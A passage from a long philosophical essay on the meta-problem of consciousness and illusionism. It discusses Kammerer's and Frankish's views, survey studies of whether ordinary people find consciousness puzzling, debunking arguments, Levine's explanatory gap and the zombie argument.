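Chalmers objected that the first version depends on the concept of an illusion, whereas people are equally resistant to the plain claim that nobody has conscious experiences. The later version can answer that people who hear this claim can ask themselves whether they seem to be having an experience. According to their unconscious theory, seeming to have an experience proves that they have one, so they will reject the claim. Realists have a simpler explanation, that illusionism seems absurd because it is false.

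Even if Kammerer is right, he has explained why people cannot believe that experience is an illusion, not why they think it isn't physical. A state that always appears to its owner, and never appears falsely, could still be a brain process. He also offers no experiments to support his theory, only an explanation of how this resistance to illusionism could arise. His best evidence for the idea of resemblance is that it recurs in the history of philosophy, for example in Aristotle and Epicurus.

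### How common the intuitions are

Most of these proposals assume that nearly everyone has problem intuitions. Chalmers adopted this as a working assumption in 2018, while acknowledging that there was little direct evidence for it. He replied to critics who doubted it in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020).

Much of the doubt goes back to a study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010), who asked philosophers and other people whether a human or a robot in a given situation saw red or felt pain. According to Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021), both groups said that the human saw red and felt pain. Most philosophers said that the robot did neither, while the other participants tended to deny that it felt pain but generally agreed that it saw red. Sytsma and Machery concluded that people without philosophical training do not group seeing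 red and feeling pain together as states that there is something it is like to be in. In *No Problem* (2019), Sytsma and Ozdemir extended the study across cultures and argued that problem intuitions are not widespread.

Chalmers answers that "seeing red" can mean just detecting red, which a robot can obviously do, while "feeling pain" is more likely to make people think of experience. He adds that people don't need a general concept of phenomenal consciousness to be puzzled, since they can wonder about pain or colour individually.

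Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo (2018) asked people more directly whether science could one day fully explain various phenomena. The more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less people expected science to explain it. But Sytsma and Ozdemir pointed out that the average answer for the vast majority of items was still on the optimistic side of the scale. People apparently think experience is harder to explain than other things, but not impossible to explain.

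Díaz compared pain with water, which philosophers often use as an example of successful reduction. He recruited 58 people online and told them that every pain involves activity in a brain region called the dorsal posterior insula, and that the location of the activity determines whether the pain feels throbbing or stabbing. A similar story described water as H₂O. Participants then rated two statements about each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

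| Statement | Average for pain | Average for water |
|---|---|---|
| Its properties are fully explained by the neural activity / chemical composition | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| It is just the neural activity / chemical composition | 4.33 | 4.59 |

The difference in the second row was small enough to be due to chance. About 80% of participants agreed with each statement about pain.

The story might have pushed people towards agreement, so Díaz gave 64 new participants the whole story, only its first paragraph, or no story. The amount of information made no significant difference, and 81% and 77% agreed with the two statements about pain. This time, though, participants agreed more strongly about water than about pain overall, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. Díaz concluded from four studies that problem intuitions are not widespread, and that when they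 do arise, their causes are unrelated to the nature of consciousness.

These results seriously challenge the claim that almost everyone finds consciousness mysterious. But most philosophers in the survey described earlier said there was a hard problem, although they were answering a different question. Díaz's samples were also small, and people who agree that brain activity "fully explains" pain may mean only that the two always vary together. Some people may also feel that pain cannot be physical but set the feeling aside because they trust neuroscientists. Chalmers expects intuitions about Mary and about swapped colours to be more robust, and Díaz did not ask about these.

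The psychologist Iris Berent studied intuitions about Mary in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* (2023). In five experiments, people tended to think that a new experience, such as seeing colour, would transform a person more than new knowledge would, because the experience seemed to them to be rooted in the body. The more bodily an experience seemed, the more transformative they judged it. If Berent is right, a person can share the intuition about Mary without thinking that experience is non-physical.

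Berent argues that knowledge and beliefs seem *less* bodily to most people than perception does. This undermines Chalmers's comparison, which assumes that beliefs seem easier than experiences to fit into the physical world. The blog post *Do regular people see a hard problem of consciousness?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2023) similarly suggests that people's initial dualism covers most or all of the mind, including thought, emotion and will. On this view, only people who already accept that thinking is physical would single out experience as nonphysical. Chalmers cites cross-cultural work by Maciej Chudek and colleagues (2013) as evidence that dualism is not merely learned from culture. That work concerned whether a self could move between bodies, so it also fits this broader dualism.

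Wording may also affect these judgments. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"* discusses research on the inferences people automatically make when reading a description. The word "zombie" brings to mind a mindless creature from a film, which may influence readers even after they learn that a philosopher's zombie behaves exactly like a person. Chalmers also mentions the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's argument that English has distorted how philosophers discuss experience. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine recommends studying these intuitions with linguistic and ethnographic methods as well as surveys.

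### If many people lack the intuitions

Illusionists can accept that most people are not puzzled by consciousness. They claim that introspection represents experiences as having special qualities. Someone may think pain has a simple, indescribable feel and still agree that it is just brain activity. Díaz's participants may have been in this position, in which case the illusion would be common even though few people are puzzled by consciousness.

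The results are harder to reconcile with theories in which the brain's model itself depicts experience as immaterial, as Graziano says the attention schema does. If this feature is built into the model, almost everyone should have the impression that experience is immaterial, even if some people judge that it is wrong. Kammerer prefers built-in explanations because the illusion is so hard to remove. His own theory would face a similar difficulty if, as Sytsma later proposed, ordinary people regard pains and colours as existing independently of the mind. Such people should have no trouble with the idea of a pain that nobody feels. Kammerer could reply that these people use "pain" to mean a condition of the body, while his theory is about the experience of it.

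If only some people are puzzled, education and culture probably explain more of the fourth step than most illusionists have thought. People may need to learn a fairly demanding idea of physical explanation from physics or philosophy before experience seems impossible to explain physically. Chalmers thinks that shared features of the mind and more variable factors like these both contribute, and that the intuitions would be worth explaining even if only a minority had them.

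Díaz also argues against realism that if consciousness were problematic by nature, the problem should be as obvious to everyone as consciousness itself. This doesn't follow, because people can be familiar with something without noticing a real problem it raises. Everybody has seen that the sky is dark at night, but very few people have wondered why so many stars don't make it bright, which was a real problem in astronomy. The surveys do weaken one argument for realism, which assumes that anybody can find the mystery of experience by looking inward.

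## From explaining the belief in qualia to denying qualia

If psychologists worked out exactly how the brain comes to judge that its experiences have special qualities, realists could accept every detail and still believe in those qualities, because explaining a belief does not usually show that it is false. For example, a good explanation of why people believe in tigers would involve tigers. Illusionists therefore need a further argument, and the best known one starts from the claim that qualia would not appear in the explanation of why people believe in them.

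### The debunking argument

Philosophers have used similar arguments against belief in gods and in objective moral truths. According to Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, what they have in common is a step from a premise about what does or doesn't explain certain mental states to a negative assessment of those states. If upbringing and a habit of seeing purposes everywhere fully explained why people believe in gods, and no god had anything to do with it, the fact that people believe would be no reason to think they are right. The argument about qualia runs as follows:

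1. Causes that have nothing to do with qualia fully explain why people believe in qualia.
2. If so, the belief is no evidence that there are qualia.
3. There is no other evidence that there are qualia.
4. So there is no reason to believe in qualia.

Frankish takes the argument from *The Conscious Mind*, where Chalmers acknowledges its force without accepting it. Many opponents of physicalism already accept something close to the first premise, since they think a zombie would say everything we say about experience, with the same conviction. People often leave the third premise unstated, but a realist who thinks we know our experiences in some special way will reject it.

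Probabilities make the second premise clearer. Let Q be the hypothesis that there are qualia, and B the observation that people believe in them. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(Q|B) = P(Q) × P(B|Q) / P(B)

If people would be just as likely to believe in qualia (B) whether or not qualia exist (Q), then P(B|Q) = P(B), and so P(Q|B) = P(Q). Someone who gave qualia a probability of 0.5 before learning what people believe should still give them 0.5 afterwards. So even if the argument succeeds, it only removes a reason for believing in qualia. To conclude that there are none, an illusionist needs a separate reason to think them unlikely.

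### The argument from anomaly

Frankish looks for such grounds in the oddness of phenomenal properties, which seem to resist physical explanation and which only the person having the experience can detect. He argues that the simplest explanation of such a property is that it is an illusion. We would say the same about a ghost that only one member of a household could see and no instrument could record. Frankish thinks zombies and Mary's discovery support illusionism at least as well as they support the view of physicalism's opponents, who cite them as evidence that science must posit something new and fundamental.

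The argument works only if people could be mistaken about phenomenal properties, and Frankish gives a separate reason to think they could. A mind has to represent a property to remember it, report it or respond to it emotionally. He imagines a "representational zombie", a creature that has phenomenal properties but no introspective representations of them, and which therefore could not form any beliefs about them. So if we know about our own phenomenal properties, we know about them through representations, and we cannot use introspection to check whether introspection is accurate. We can check a colour by moving closer or using an instrument, but we have no similar check on introspection. Pereboom thinks this is why people find it harder to believe that introspection is wrong about feels than that vision is wrong about colours.

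Resistance to explanation is by itself only a weak sign of illusion. Newton's theory could not explain a slight shift in Mercury's orbit, yet the shift was real. But astronomers anywhere could measure that shift, so Frankish's argument depends heavily on the fact that phenomenal properties show up from only one viewpoint. A physicalist realist can explain this fact. Only my brain has the right connections to detect my toothache by introspection, just as only I can tell where my arm is without looking. Scientists who examine my brain may be observing the same toothache without recognising it as one. In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) defends a view of this kind, tracing the apparent anomaly to the special concepts people use in introspection. If she is right, physicalists can explain the anomaly without denying experience.

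### Could qualia be part of the explanation?

A physicalist can use the same idea against the first premise of the debunking argument. Physicists could in principle explain my belief that there is a table in front of me by describing particles and light. As Chalmers points out, they would not mention a table, but the table might still have caused my belief. Similarly, if the look of red is a state of the visual system, and introspection responds to that state, then a neural explanation of people's belief in the look of red includes the look of red, described in other terms. Their belief would then be evidence that the look of red exists.

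This saves qualia only if the cause fits the belief well enough. If weather balloons cause reports of alien spacecraft, we don't conclude that alien spacecraft exist and are balloons. But people who learned that lightning was an electrical discharge still believed in lightning, and gave up only the idea that Zeus threw it. Frankish thinks qualia are like the spacecraft, while weak illusionists think they are like lightning. When physicalists identify the feel of an experience with a functional property, Frankish suspects that this sounds plausible only because a creature with that property would *judge* that its experience had a feel. The debunking argument can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about the causes.

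Dualists who think that experience has no physical effects cannot count it among the causes of what people say. Chalmers suggested two ways for a dualist to respond. A dualist could say that a belief about how red feels has an experience of red as one of its parts, so no explanation that leaves out the experience could explain the whole belief. A dualist could also say that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, so their beliefs about them are justified whatever caused them. About a quarter of the published replies to Chalmers's paper on the meta-problem discussed illusionism, especially debunking arguments, and he later answered these replies separately in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (Chalmers, 2020).

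Chalmers admits to some discomfort with both answers, because so much of the process that leads to these beliefs would go on without any help from consciousness. He expresses the discomfort in a separate argument:

1. There is an explanation of people's intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is, and the intuitions are correct, then their being correct is a coincidence.
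3. It is not a coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

"Intuitions" here are dispositions that even a zombie could have, so it doesn't help to say that beliefs contain experiences or that acquaintance justifies them. A dualist might reply that laws of nature match experiences to brain processes, but we would be remarkably lucky to have these laws rather than ones under which people felt pleasure whenever their brains made them complain of pain. *Consciousness and Coincidence* (Pautz 2020) examines this apparent luck. Physicalist realists have an advantage here, because the match is unremarkable if experiences are the physical states that produce the complaints. Chalmers thinks the most promising reply for a realist of any kind is that consciousness carries out some of the processes behind the intuitions and so helps cause them. He concedes that it is far from clear how it could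 play precisely this role.

### What an explanation of the belief could settle

White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, raises a more general objection to the first premise. He argues that nobody can tell which explanation of people's reports is correct without taking a position on the hard problem. Suppose neuroscientists found that whenever the brain is in a certain perceptual state, an introspective model attributes a special mental state to the person. A dualist could say that a non-physical experience accompanies this process or helps to carry it out. A physicalist realist could identify the experience with the perceptual state, or even with the model. An illusionist could say that nothing has the properties the model attributes. All three would expect the same reports. White concludes that studying the reports can rule out only a position that cannot account for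 them at all, and he thinks all three positions can.

This is a good reason not to expect that discovering a mechanism would end the dispute. Still, the details of the mechanism could matter more than White suggests. They might show whether introspection distorts perceptual states or only omits detail, and strong illusionism requires that it distort them.

Frankish also thinks realists have more to prove. In a 2019 paper, which Closer To Truth summarises, he asks what could justify people's confidence that consciousness exists if science had explained all their intuitions about it. He calls this the hard meta-problem, and expects realists could solve it only with ambitious metaphysics, such as a non-physical mind.

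### Would beings without qualia talk about them?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, instead used the causes of people's talk about consciousness to argue against epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness exists but has no effect on the physical world. He asks readers to close their eyes, notice that they are aware of being aware, and say so aloud. Their lips move, apparently because of what they noticed. Yet if zombies are possible, each reader's zombie twin says the same words for exactly the same physical reasons. Chalmers accepts this consequence. He describes his own zombie twin writing about the mysteries of consciousness and calls the situation "at once delightful and disturbing".

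Yudkowsky finds it absurd that there should be a mysterious redness of red and also an entirely separate reason why philosophers write about it. He thinks even Descartes had a simpler theory, because Descartes allowed the soul to move the lips. Yudkowsky still thinks consciousness exists. In his view, whatever people are talking about when they talk about consciousness must be among the physical causes of their talk, so a world with all the same physical causes would contain consciousness too.

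The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander questioned part of this reasoning in June 2025, in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*. As he presents Yudkowsky's argument, it relies on the claim that beings without qualia would be extremely unlikely to discuss them at length. A philosopher's zombie talks about qualia by definition, since it is a physical duplicate of somebody who does. Alexander instead imagines beings with all of our abilities but no experience, makes no assumption about whether they report any, and tries to work out what they would say:

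1. Some of their mental processing is available for speech and some is not. For example, they may read "Paris in the the springtime" and report only one "the", as people often do.
2. One of them sees a rose and calls it red. When asked how it knows, it cannot describe its photoreceptors, because it may never have heard of them. It also wouldn't say that its mouth simply moved, because it can tell speaking from an involuntary spasm. It has to say something like "I received some visual information and could tell from it that the rose was red."
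3. This information cannot be a verbal description, because the being can draw the rose, with its petals in the right places and the correct bend in the stem. The information must be laid out something like a picture.
4. The colours in the picture cannot take the form of numbers that the being has to read. Nobody could look at a grid of colour codes for a tenth of a second and say what it depicted, yet people can do this with a scene that contains thousands of times as many points.
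5. So each point must convey its colour immediately, in a way that the being cannot break down any further.

Alexander supposes the being then reports that every point gives it an "irreducible sudden intuitive sense" of a colour, and asks how this differs from reporting the mysterious redness of red.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks. People read colour codes slowly because they must see and then interpret the digits, but a computer can use the same numbers immediately. The brain might therefore store colours as something like numbers, if the systems behind speech could use the result without access to the code. With this change, Alexander's mechanism closely resembles Drescher's symbols and Pereboom's labels. It explains why a being without qualia would find red simple and impossible to analyse, but not why the being would also think that no physical process could account for red.

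Even so, Alexander's argument makes it less surprising that beings without qualia would say at least some of what we say. He was unsure what followed from this. If people can talk about qualia without having them, epiphenomenalists no longer need qualia to explain the talk, but it remains a baffling coincidence that people who say they have qualia also have them. He thought the argument might help illusionists most, although he could not see how they would explain the apparent fact that there is "someone" there to appreciate the redness. Yudkowsky can still object to the coincidence in epiphenomenalism, however likely the talk would be without qualia.

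Some physicalists go further and hold that when a zombie says "I am conscious", the word "conscious" refers to whatever physical state normally causes it to say so, which makes the claim true. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines Zombie Chalmers and Zombie Dennett arguing about whether qualia exist, and thinks that in the zombie world, at least, Zombie Dennett must be right to deny it.

Illusionists have to say that we are all zombies in the technical sense, since a zombie lacks only phenomenal consciousness. Chalmers also describes zombies as "all dark inside", but Frankish denies that this follows from their lack of phenomenal consciousness. In his view, having an inner life means having sensory states, reacting to them in many ways and being introspectively aware of them, so zombies would have one. He thinks people who picture a zombie as dark inside are mistakenly imagining a creature with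 a different capacity for introspection. Frankish acknowledges that he would have to solve the illusion problem to show that he is right.

### Two senses of "seem"

Many philosophers think illusionism fails regardless of these arguments. They accept that a straight stick can look bent in water, but argue that an experience cannot seem painful without being painful. Searle wrote that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". Galen Strawson similarly argues that any illusion of having an experience would already be an experience. The objection was still current in 2026, when *From cacophony to hierarchy* attributed it to Chalmers's paper on the meta-problem. Chalmers reports the objection there but rejects it. He thinks strong illusionism is false, but coherent because an illusionist can treat an illusion as a false judgment rather than an experience.

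One can set out the objection in two premises:

1. It seems to me that I am having an experience with a greenish feel.
2. If it seems to me that I am having such an experience, then I am having one.

"Seem" can mean two things here. In the *felt* sense, it seems to me that I am having a greenish experience if I am undergoing something that feels just like one. The second premise is then trivially true, but illusionists reject the first, because it implies that something has a greenish feel. In the *represented* sense, it seems to me that I am having a greenish experience if my introspective system represents me as having one. Illusionists accept the first premise in this sense, but the second is no longer trivial, because representations can be wrong. The objection works only if both premises are true in the same sense of "seem", so it needs more support than it usually gets.

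A realist would have to show, without assuming it from the start, that people know they have felt seemings, or else show that nothing could be represented as greenish unless something felt greenish. An illusionist would have to show that represented seemings are enough to explain why experience is so vivid and convincing to the person who has it. Frankish accepts that this is a major challenge, but says that illusionists face it even without Searle's objection. He also agrees with Searle to some extent. Accurate and inaccurate introspective representations of a feel would seem the same to the subject, so a person could not notice that the feel was missing.

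Frankish discusses another version of the objection, prompted by remarks from the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin. Someone who doubts that there is a green patch on the wall can still claim that there *seems* to be one. They can't retreat any further, because it makes no sense to say that there only seems to seem to be one. Frankish replies that being cautious about the wall does not make anyone an authority on their own mind. A person who says "it seems green" withdraws a claim about the wall, but need not have discovered a greenish feel. We normally accept such reports without question, but Frankish, following Dennett, compares this with the authority that novelists have over their characters. Nobody can correct a novelist about the colour of the heroine's eyes, because the novelist decides what colour they are.

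Tartaglia's *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* raises a different objection. When he closes his eyes and seems to see a vivid red patch, a physicalist illusionist must say that he is strongly inclined to judge that there is one, although there is no such patch in his brain or anywhere else. Tartaglia argues that this judgment then has causes but no rational basis, so making it is a bit like being unable to stop oneself from uttering a sentence. He also thinks illusionism should shake our confidence in physics, because people developed their physical picture of the world by relying on experience. In the same way, if historians discovered that a book central to a thousand years of Egyptology was completely unreliable, they would have to doubt much of what they believed about ancient Egypt. Tartaglia is himself an illusionist, but he rejects physicalism.

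In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish replies that illusionism does not make experience unreliable about the world. Someone who judges that they are seeing a red postbox may be right about the postbox even if they are wrong that their experience has a reddish feel. This seems a sufficient answer to the worry about physics, since measurements depend on telling instrument readings apart, not on the nature of the feel. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) raises a related question about what first-person reports are evidence *of*, if the conviction that there is a redness is not evidence of redness. An illusionist can say that they are evidence of what is going on in the brain. Tartaglia's visual system is probably in a state similar to the one a real red patch would cause, so his judgment is not arbitrary. But he is right that a person would no longer have the reason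 they think they have for the judgment.

### The regress and the missing audience

A realist may accept the distinction between felt and represented seemings and still think that represented seemings depend on felt ones. On this view, an introspective representation could create a convincing illusion of a greenish experience only by presenting it in a greenish way, and so would have a greenish feel of its own. If the illusionist says that this feel is also an illusion, the same problem arises for whatever represents it, and so on without end.

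Frankish stops the regress at the first step by denying that a representation of something greenish has to feel greenish, just as the word "green" does not have to be printed in green ink. He thinks that what an introspective state represents depends on its causes and its role in the mind. Pereboom gives a different answer, which Frankish thinks is also open to illusionists. Pereboom allows that the introspective representation *appears* to have a feel, but says that this appearance is inaccurate too. He argues that this does not lead to an infinite regress. One reason might be that a further illusion is necessary only when people attend to the representation itself, which they can do only a few times before losing track. However, the last level must still contain a representation that depicts a feel without appearing to have one, so Pereboom's answer seems to depend on Frankish's at some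 point.

Frankish's answer requires an account of how a brain could represent phenomenal properties if there have never been any. Balog argues that illusionists face a dilemma. If introspective concepts refer to properties that nothing has, it would take a miracle to connect people's minds with so many different properties of that kind. If the concepts refer to nothing, they should be meaningless, but they don't seem to be. We can explain how people came to think about ghosts by saying that appearances misled them, but Balog thinks illusionists cannot explain the concept of an appearance in the same way.

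One of Frankish's suggestions is that these concepts have two parts. People may have a general idea of a simple, intrinsic and immediately known property of experience, which they could have inherited, learned or worked out for themselves. They can also recognise particular sensory states. Together, these give them the concept of "this kind of phenomenal property", much as a credulous guest at a séance might think about "that kind of ectoplasm". The guest's thought is meaningful even though ectoplasm doesn't exist, because each part of the thought makes sense. The suggestion seems to avoid the dilemma. It would also explain why people have so many concepts of this kind, since they can recognise many different sensory states. Frankish, who describes his remarks as preliminary, still needs to say more about the general idea, particularly how a brain could represent a property as felt and not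 merely as simple and hidden.

Another objection is that an illusion requires an audience, which would presumably have to be conscious. Dennett called the idea of an inner stage with an observer the Cartesian theatre, and illusionists follow him in rejecting it. Frankish argues that the brain doesn't need an inner observer for its representations of the outside world, so it doesn't need one for its representations of itself either. Once the brain has registered that a state is a pain, different systems can use that information to direct attention to the pain, avoid its cause, remember it and produce complaints about it, without any of them observing an inner display. The subject of the illusion is the whole organism, or at least its central nervous system.

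Frankish can still accept that there is something like a display. If Humphrey is right, evolution shaped feedback loops in the brain because of how they affect the animal that monitors them. Frankish points out that such loops would add something new, whereas the Cartesian theatre only presents again what the brain has already registered. He also suggests there could be many small displays in different places, like the fringe events at a festival, with no main performance.

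The answer works well if being fooled means forming false representations and acting on them. A candle under a thermostat can make it turn off the heating in a cold room, even though there is nobody inside the thermostat. But Alexander's "someone" who appreciates the redness is more than a system that forms false representations and acts on them. An illusionist must treat the impression that there is such a person as part of what the brain represents, and explain that impression too.

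### Knowing experience by acquaintance

Realists who reject the third premise of the debunking argument often say that we don't need evidence for our experiences, because we are acquainted with them. Shabasson quotes Goff's remark that all there is to a feeling is how it feels, and that "when you feel it, you know how it feels". Chalmers describes acquaintance as a basic relation that people have to every phenomenal property of their experience simply by having the experience. On this view, no representation or causal process comes between them and the property, so there is nothing that could introduce an error.

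Frankish objects that this certainty would be useless. To think or talk about an experience, a person has to represent it, and representations can be wrong. So even if acquaintance were perfectly reliable, people could never pass its certainty on to anyone else, or even to the parts of their own minds that reason, remember and decide. He concludes that acquaintance would be "psychologically inert". He also thinks the theory implies that people's reactions to an experience make no difference to how it feels, which would be odd. Since the parts of a physical organism get information by representing it, acquaintance seems to require a subject that exists before any representation. Frankish finds such a subject mysterious, because nothing would prevent a stone from being one.

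Levine, who defends acquaintance, has a similar worry. In the summary of his 2019 paper, he says it is "unclear" how our acquaintance with the contents of experience could provide data for a theory of consciousness.

Balog's version of realism avoids much of this. She is a physicalist who holds that when people introspect on a present experience, their concept of it contains the experience itself, much as a quotation refers to a word by including it. The thought therefore cannot occur without the experience, and because both are physical states, the experience can affect what the person says and does. She compares this with Descartes's observation that he could not be wrong that he was thinking. If I reflect on my thought that new intelligent species might come into being, my reflection contains that thought, so I can't be mistaken about having it. She argues that I am equally certain of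 my anger when I reflect on feeling angry.

From this point of view, Balog thinks, illusionism amounts to claiming "I am aware of what appears to be this experience, but it does not exist", which she says anyone can see is false. She acknowledges that the claim doesn't sound absurd when illusionists express it in terms of representations and functions. But "water is not H₂O" doesn't sound absurd to someone who knows no chemistry either, and it is false because it says the same thing as "water is not water".

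Frankish had already questioned the idea that a representation refers to an experience by containing it. Putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron. As Rey points out, some mechanism would have to detect the relevant features of the experience and make them available to the rest of the mind, and that mechanism could make mistakes.

A further difficulty is that containing something guarantees only that it exists. The sentence "This sentence is printed in gold" contains the thing it is about but can still be false. Similarly, Balog's account may guarantee that a person who introspects their anger is in some real state, which Frankish accepts, but it does not guarantee that the state has the felt quality the person attributes to it. Balog fills this gap by claiming that "appearance and reality come to the same thing" for experience, but illusionists dispute this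 claim when they separate the two senses of "seem".

Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, argues that the problem is general. She considers Anna Giustina's proposal that a primitive form of introspection gives people infallible knowledge of their experiences. According to Beghetto, one notion of infallibility leaves illusionism coherent, while the other makes it doubtful that primitive introspection is infallible.

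Certainty may even count against realism. Frankish endorses the philosopher Amber Ross's argument that real things do not depend on what people believe about them. If phenomenal properties are real, a person should be able to have a false belief about an experience they are attending to. But it is very hard to describe a convincing case, and most people feel that such a mistake is impossible. Frankish thinks this makes phenomenal properties look more like the contents of a story. But Descartes's example suggests that this conclusion does not follow. Believing is a kind of thinking, so nobody can falsely believe that they are thinking, but thinking is still real.

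### Is it obvious that people feel pain?

Chalmers does not rest his case against illusionism on showing that it is incoherent. His preferred argument resembles one by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who offered his own two hands as proof that things exist outside the mind:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever does.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

An illusionist may answer that people do feel pain in a functional sense, since they detect damage, dislike it and try to make it stop. Chalmers thinks this misses the point, because people find it obvious that they feel pain in the phenomenal sense. He thinks a consistent illusionist should reject the first premise and accept that this means denying something that seems undeniable.

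Illusionists can add that their theory predicts that people will find the premise obvious. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find this obvious. He admits that the illusionist has more interesting things to say in this exchange, while the realist mainly insists that the premise is true.

Kammerer argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that defenders of this argument cannot adequately support its crucial premise. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (2024) defends Moore's original proof but concludes that Chalmers's argument cannot refute illusionism. Neither objection gives realists a reason to stop believing the premise. Most people are more confident that they have felt pain than in any theory about the brain, and it can be reasonable to reject a theory because it conflicts with something we are more sure of.

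Whether it is reasonable to reject illusionism because we are sure that we feel pain depends partly on how well illusionists can explain why we are so sure. A sceptic who says that my hands might be an illusion usually has no detailed account of what produces the illusion. An illusionist with a complete and well-tested account of why people are so sure that they feel pain would be in a much better position. Frankish admits that illusionists can so far offer only "vague sketches" of how the illusion might arise.

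## Whether the explanatory gap remains

Suppose neuroscientists turned those sketches into a complete theory of why the person looking at the tomato judges that red has a special quality. Many philosophers would still ask why the tomato looks like anything to that person. This question goes back to the argument in which Levine named the explanatory gap.

### Heat and pain

Levine started from an argument against materialism by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who compared the statements "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres". According to Kripke, statements like these, if true, must be true in every possible world, yet both seem as though they could have been false. We can explain this impression away for heat, because people who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are imagining something else that causes sensations of warmth. We can't say the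 same about pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. Kripke took this as a reason to deny that pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Levine thought the argument proved less than that, since we can sometimes imagine things that are in fact impossible. But he wanted to know why the two cases differ, and he found the answer in what each statement explains:

1. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever has certain effects, such as warming us and making the mercury in thermometers expand.
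2. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules produce these effects, so there is nothing left to explain about heat.
3. People also think of pain as something with certain effects, such as warning us of damage and making us avoid its cause.
4. Neuroscience can show how C-fibres produce these effects.
5. But people also think of pain as something that feels a certain way, and nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel like that.

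Colour vision illustrates the last step. One physical process takes place when we look at ripe apples and another when we look at cucumbers. It seems just as easy to imagine the look of red coming from the cucumber process as from the apple process, so neither process explains the look that goes with it.

The explanatory gap remains even if pain is described more abstractly. A functionalist identifies pain with a state that plays a certain role, whatever the state is made of. Block imagined the whole nation of China organised to play that role, and it seems possible that such a nation would feel no pain. Levine's later paper *On Leaving Out What It's Like* makes the same objection to functionalism using creatures with missing or inverted qualia.

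Explanations have to stop somewhere. Levine knew of no deeper law that fixes the strength of gravity, but this didn't trouble him, because he thought we should expect brute facts like that in basic physics. But only highly organised systems have minds, and a materialist should expect to understand what such systems do from the workings of their parts. This is a good answer to a materialist, but a dualist who treats experience as fundamental would accept brute facts about both physics and experience.

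The gap also makes it hard to find out which identity is true. Aliens might act as we do when we are in pain, but have a hydraulic nervous system in which D-valves open instead of C-fibres firing. They feel no pain if pain is C-fibre firing, but they do if pain is "C-fibre firing or D-valve opening". Levine could think of no evidence that would decide between these hypotheses, because we don't know which properties of C-fibres are responsible for the feel. He thought materialists could escape the argument only by denying or dissolving the intuition behind it. This would require "more of an eliminationist line" about qualia than many of them were prepared to take, though strong illusionists have since taken it.

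### A self-monitor without feeling

The self-perception account covers much more than a theory about C-fibres does. A complete version would describe the visual state, its place in a quality space, the brain's model of its own attention, any higher-order states and feedback loops, and how all this leads to the judgment that red cannot be physical. But Polger and Sufka note that the puzzle about pain arises again for every brain process, and it seems to arise for processes that monitor other processes too. It seems that the whole system could run, and produce every judgment and complaint, without anyone feeling anything.

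The zombie argument uses this impression to argue against physicalism. Let P be a complete physical description of our world, including every monitor, loop and self-model in it. Let Q be the statement that somebody has an experience with a felt quality, and let ¬Q be its denial.

1. P & ¬Q is conceivable.
2. If P & ¬Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P & ¬Q is possible and Q is true, then physical facts, including all the facts about self-monitoring, are not enough for experience.
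4. Q is true.
5. So physical facts are not enough for experience.

Balog points out that strong illusionists can accept the first three premises, assume that physical facts are enough for everything that exists, and conclude that Q is false. On this view, P & ¬Q is true of our own world, so it is hardly surprising that we can conceive of it. Physicalists can therefore reject any one of three premises, though each option has a drawback.

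| Who | Premise they reject | What they then have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | 1 | Why so many people think they can conceive of zombies |
| Balog and Papineau | 2 | Why we can conceive of something impossible |
| Frankish | 4 | Why people believe Q |

The self-perception account weakens the zombie argument in one respect. If people know their sensory states through a picture that leaves out the neurons, they will see no contradiction in supposing the neurons are present without the felt quality. They would find zombies conceivable even if experience were entirely physical. So the apparent conceivability of zombies is poor evidence against physicalism, but this doesn't explain why any state feels the way it does.

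Opinion is still sharply divided on whether anything could explain qualia. Weisberg and Rosenthal wrote in 2025 that their higher-order theory leaves nothing unexplained. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) calls the gap "structural, not empirical". It argues that no further facts about the brain could close the gap, because scientific findings do not depend on anyone's point of view, whereas the redness of red is by definition how something appears to a particular subject. But the paper also holds that mental descriptions may be irreducible to physical ones even when they describe the same events. Many physicalists would agree, since they accept a gap between the descriptions and deny only that mental and physical things are distinct.

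### Is it really conceivable?

Dennett thought that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not tried hard enough. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he described a "zimbo", a zombie that monitors its own internal states, including the states that do the monitoring. A zimbo would believe that it was conscious and would defend this belief under questioning, and Dennett saw no real difference between it and a conscious person. In 1995 he compared removing consciousness from such a creature with removing health from a body while leaving all its functions and powers intact. In his view, people who describe either one have not conceived of anything.

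The comparison assumes what is in dispute. Anyone who understands the word "health" will agree that health consists largely in the body working well, but people who understand the word "pain" disagree about whether pain consists in self-monitoring. Still, Dennett is right that a vague mental picture of a zombie proves very little. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, sets a higher standard. At a minimum, a situation is conceivable only if reasoning alone cannot rule it out, and in a stricter sense only if one can clearly and distinctly imagine it. Without a complete theory of self-monitoring to reason from, nobody can yet be sure that zombies meet this standard. But it is hard to see what kind of detail would rule them out. We can learn what a monitor can do from its details, but as Levine argued, we can know what a state does without knowing why it feels as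 it does.

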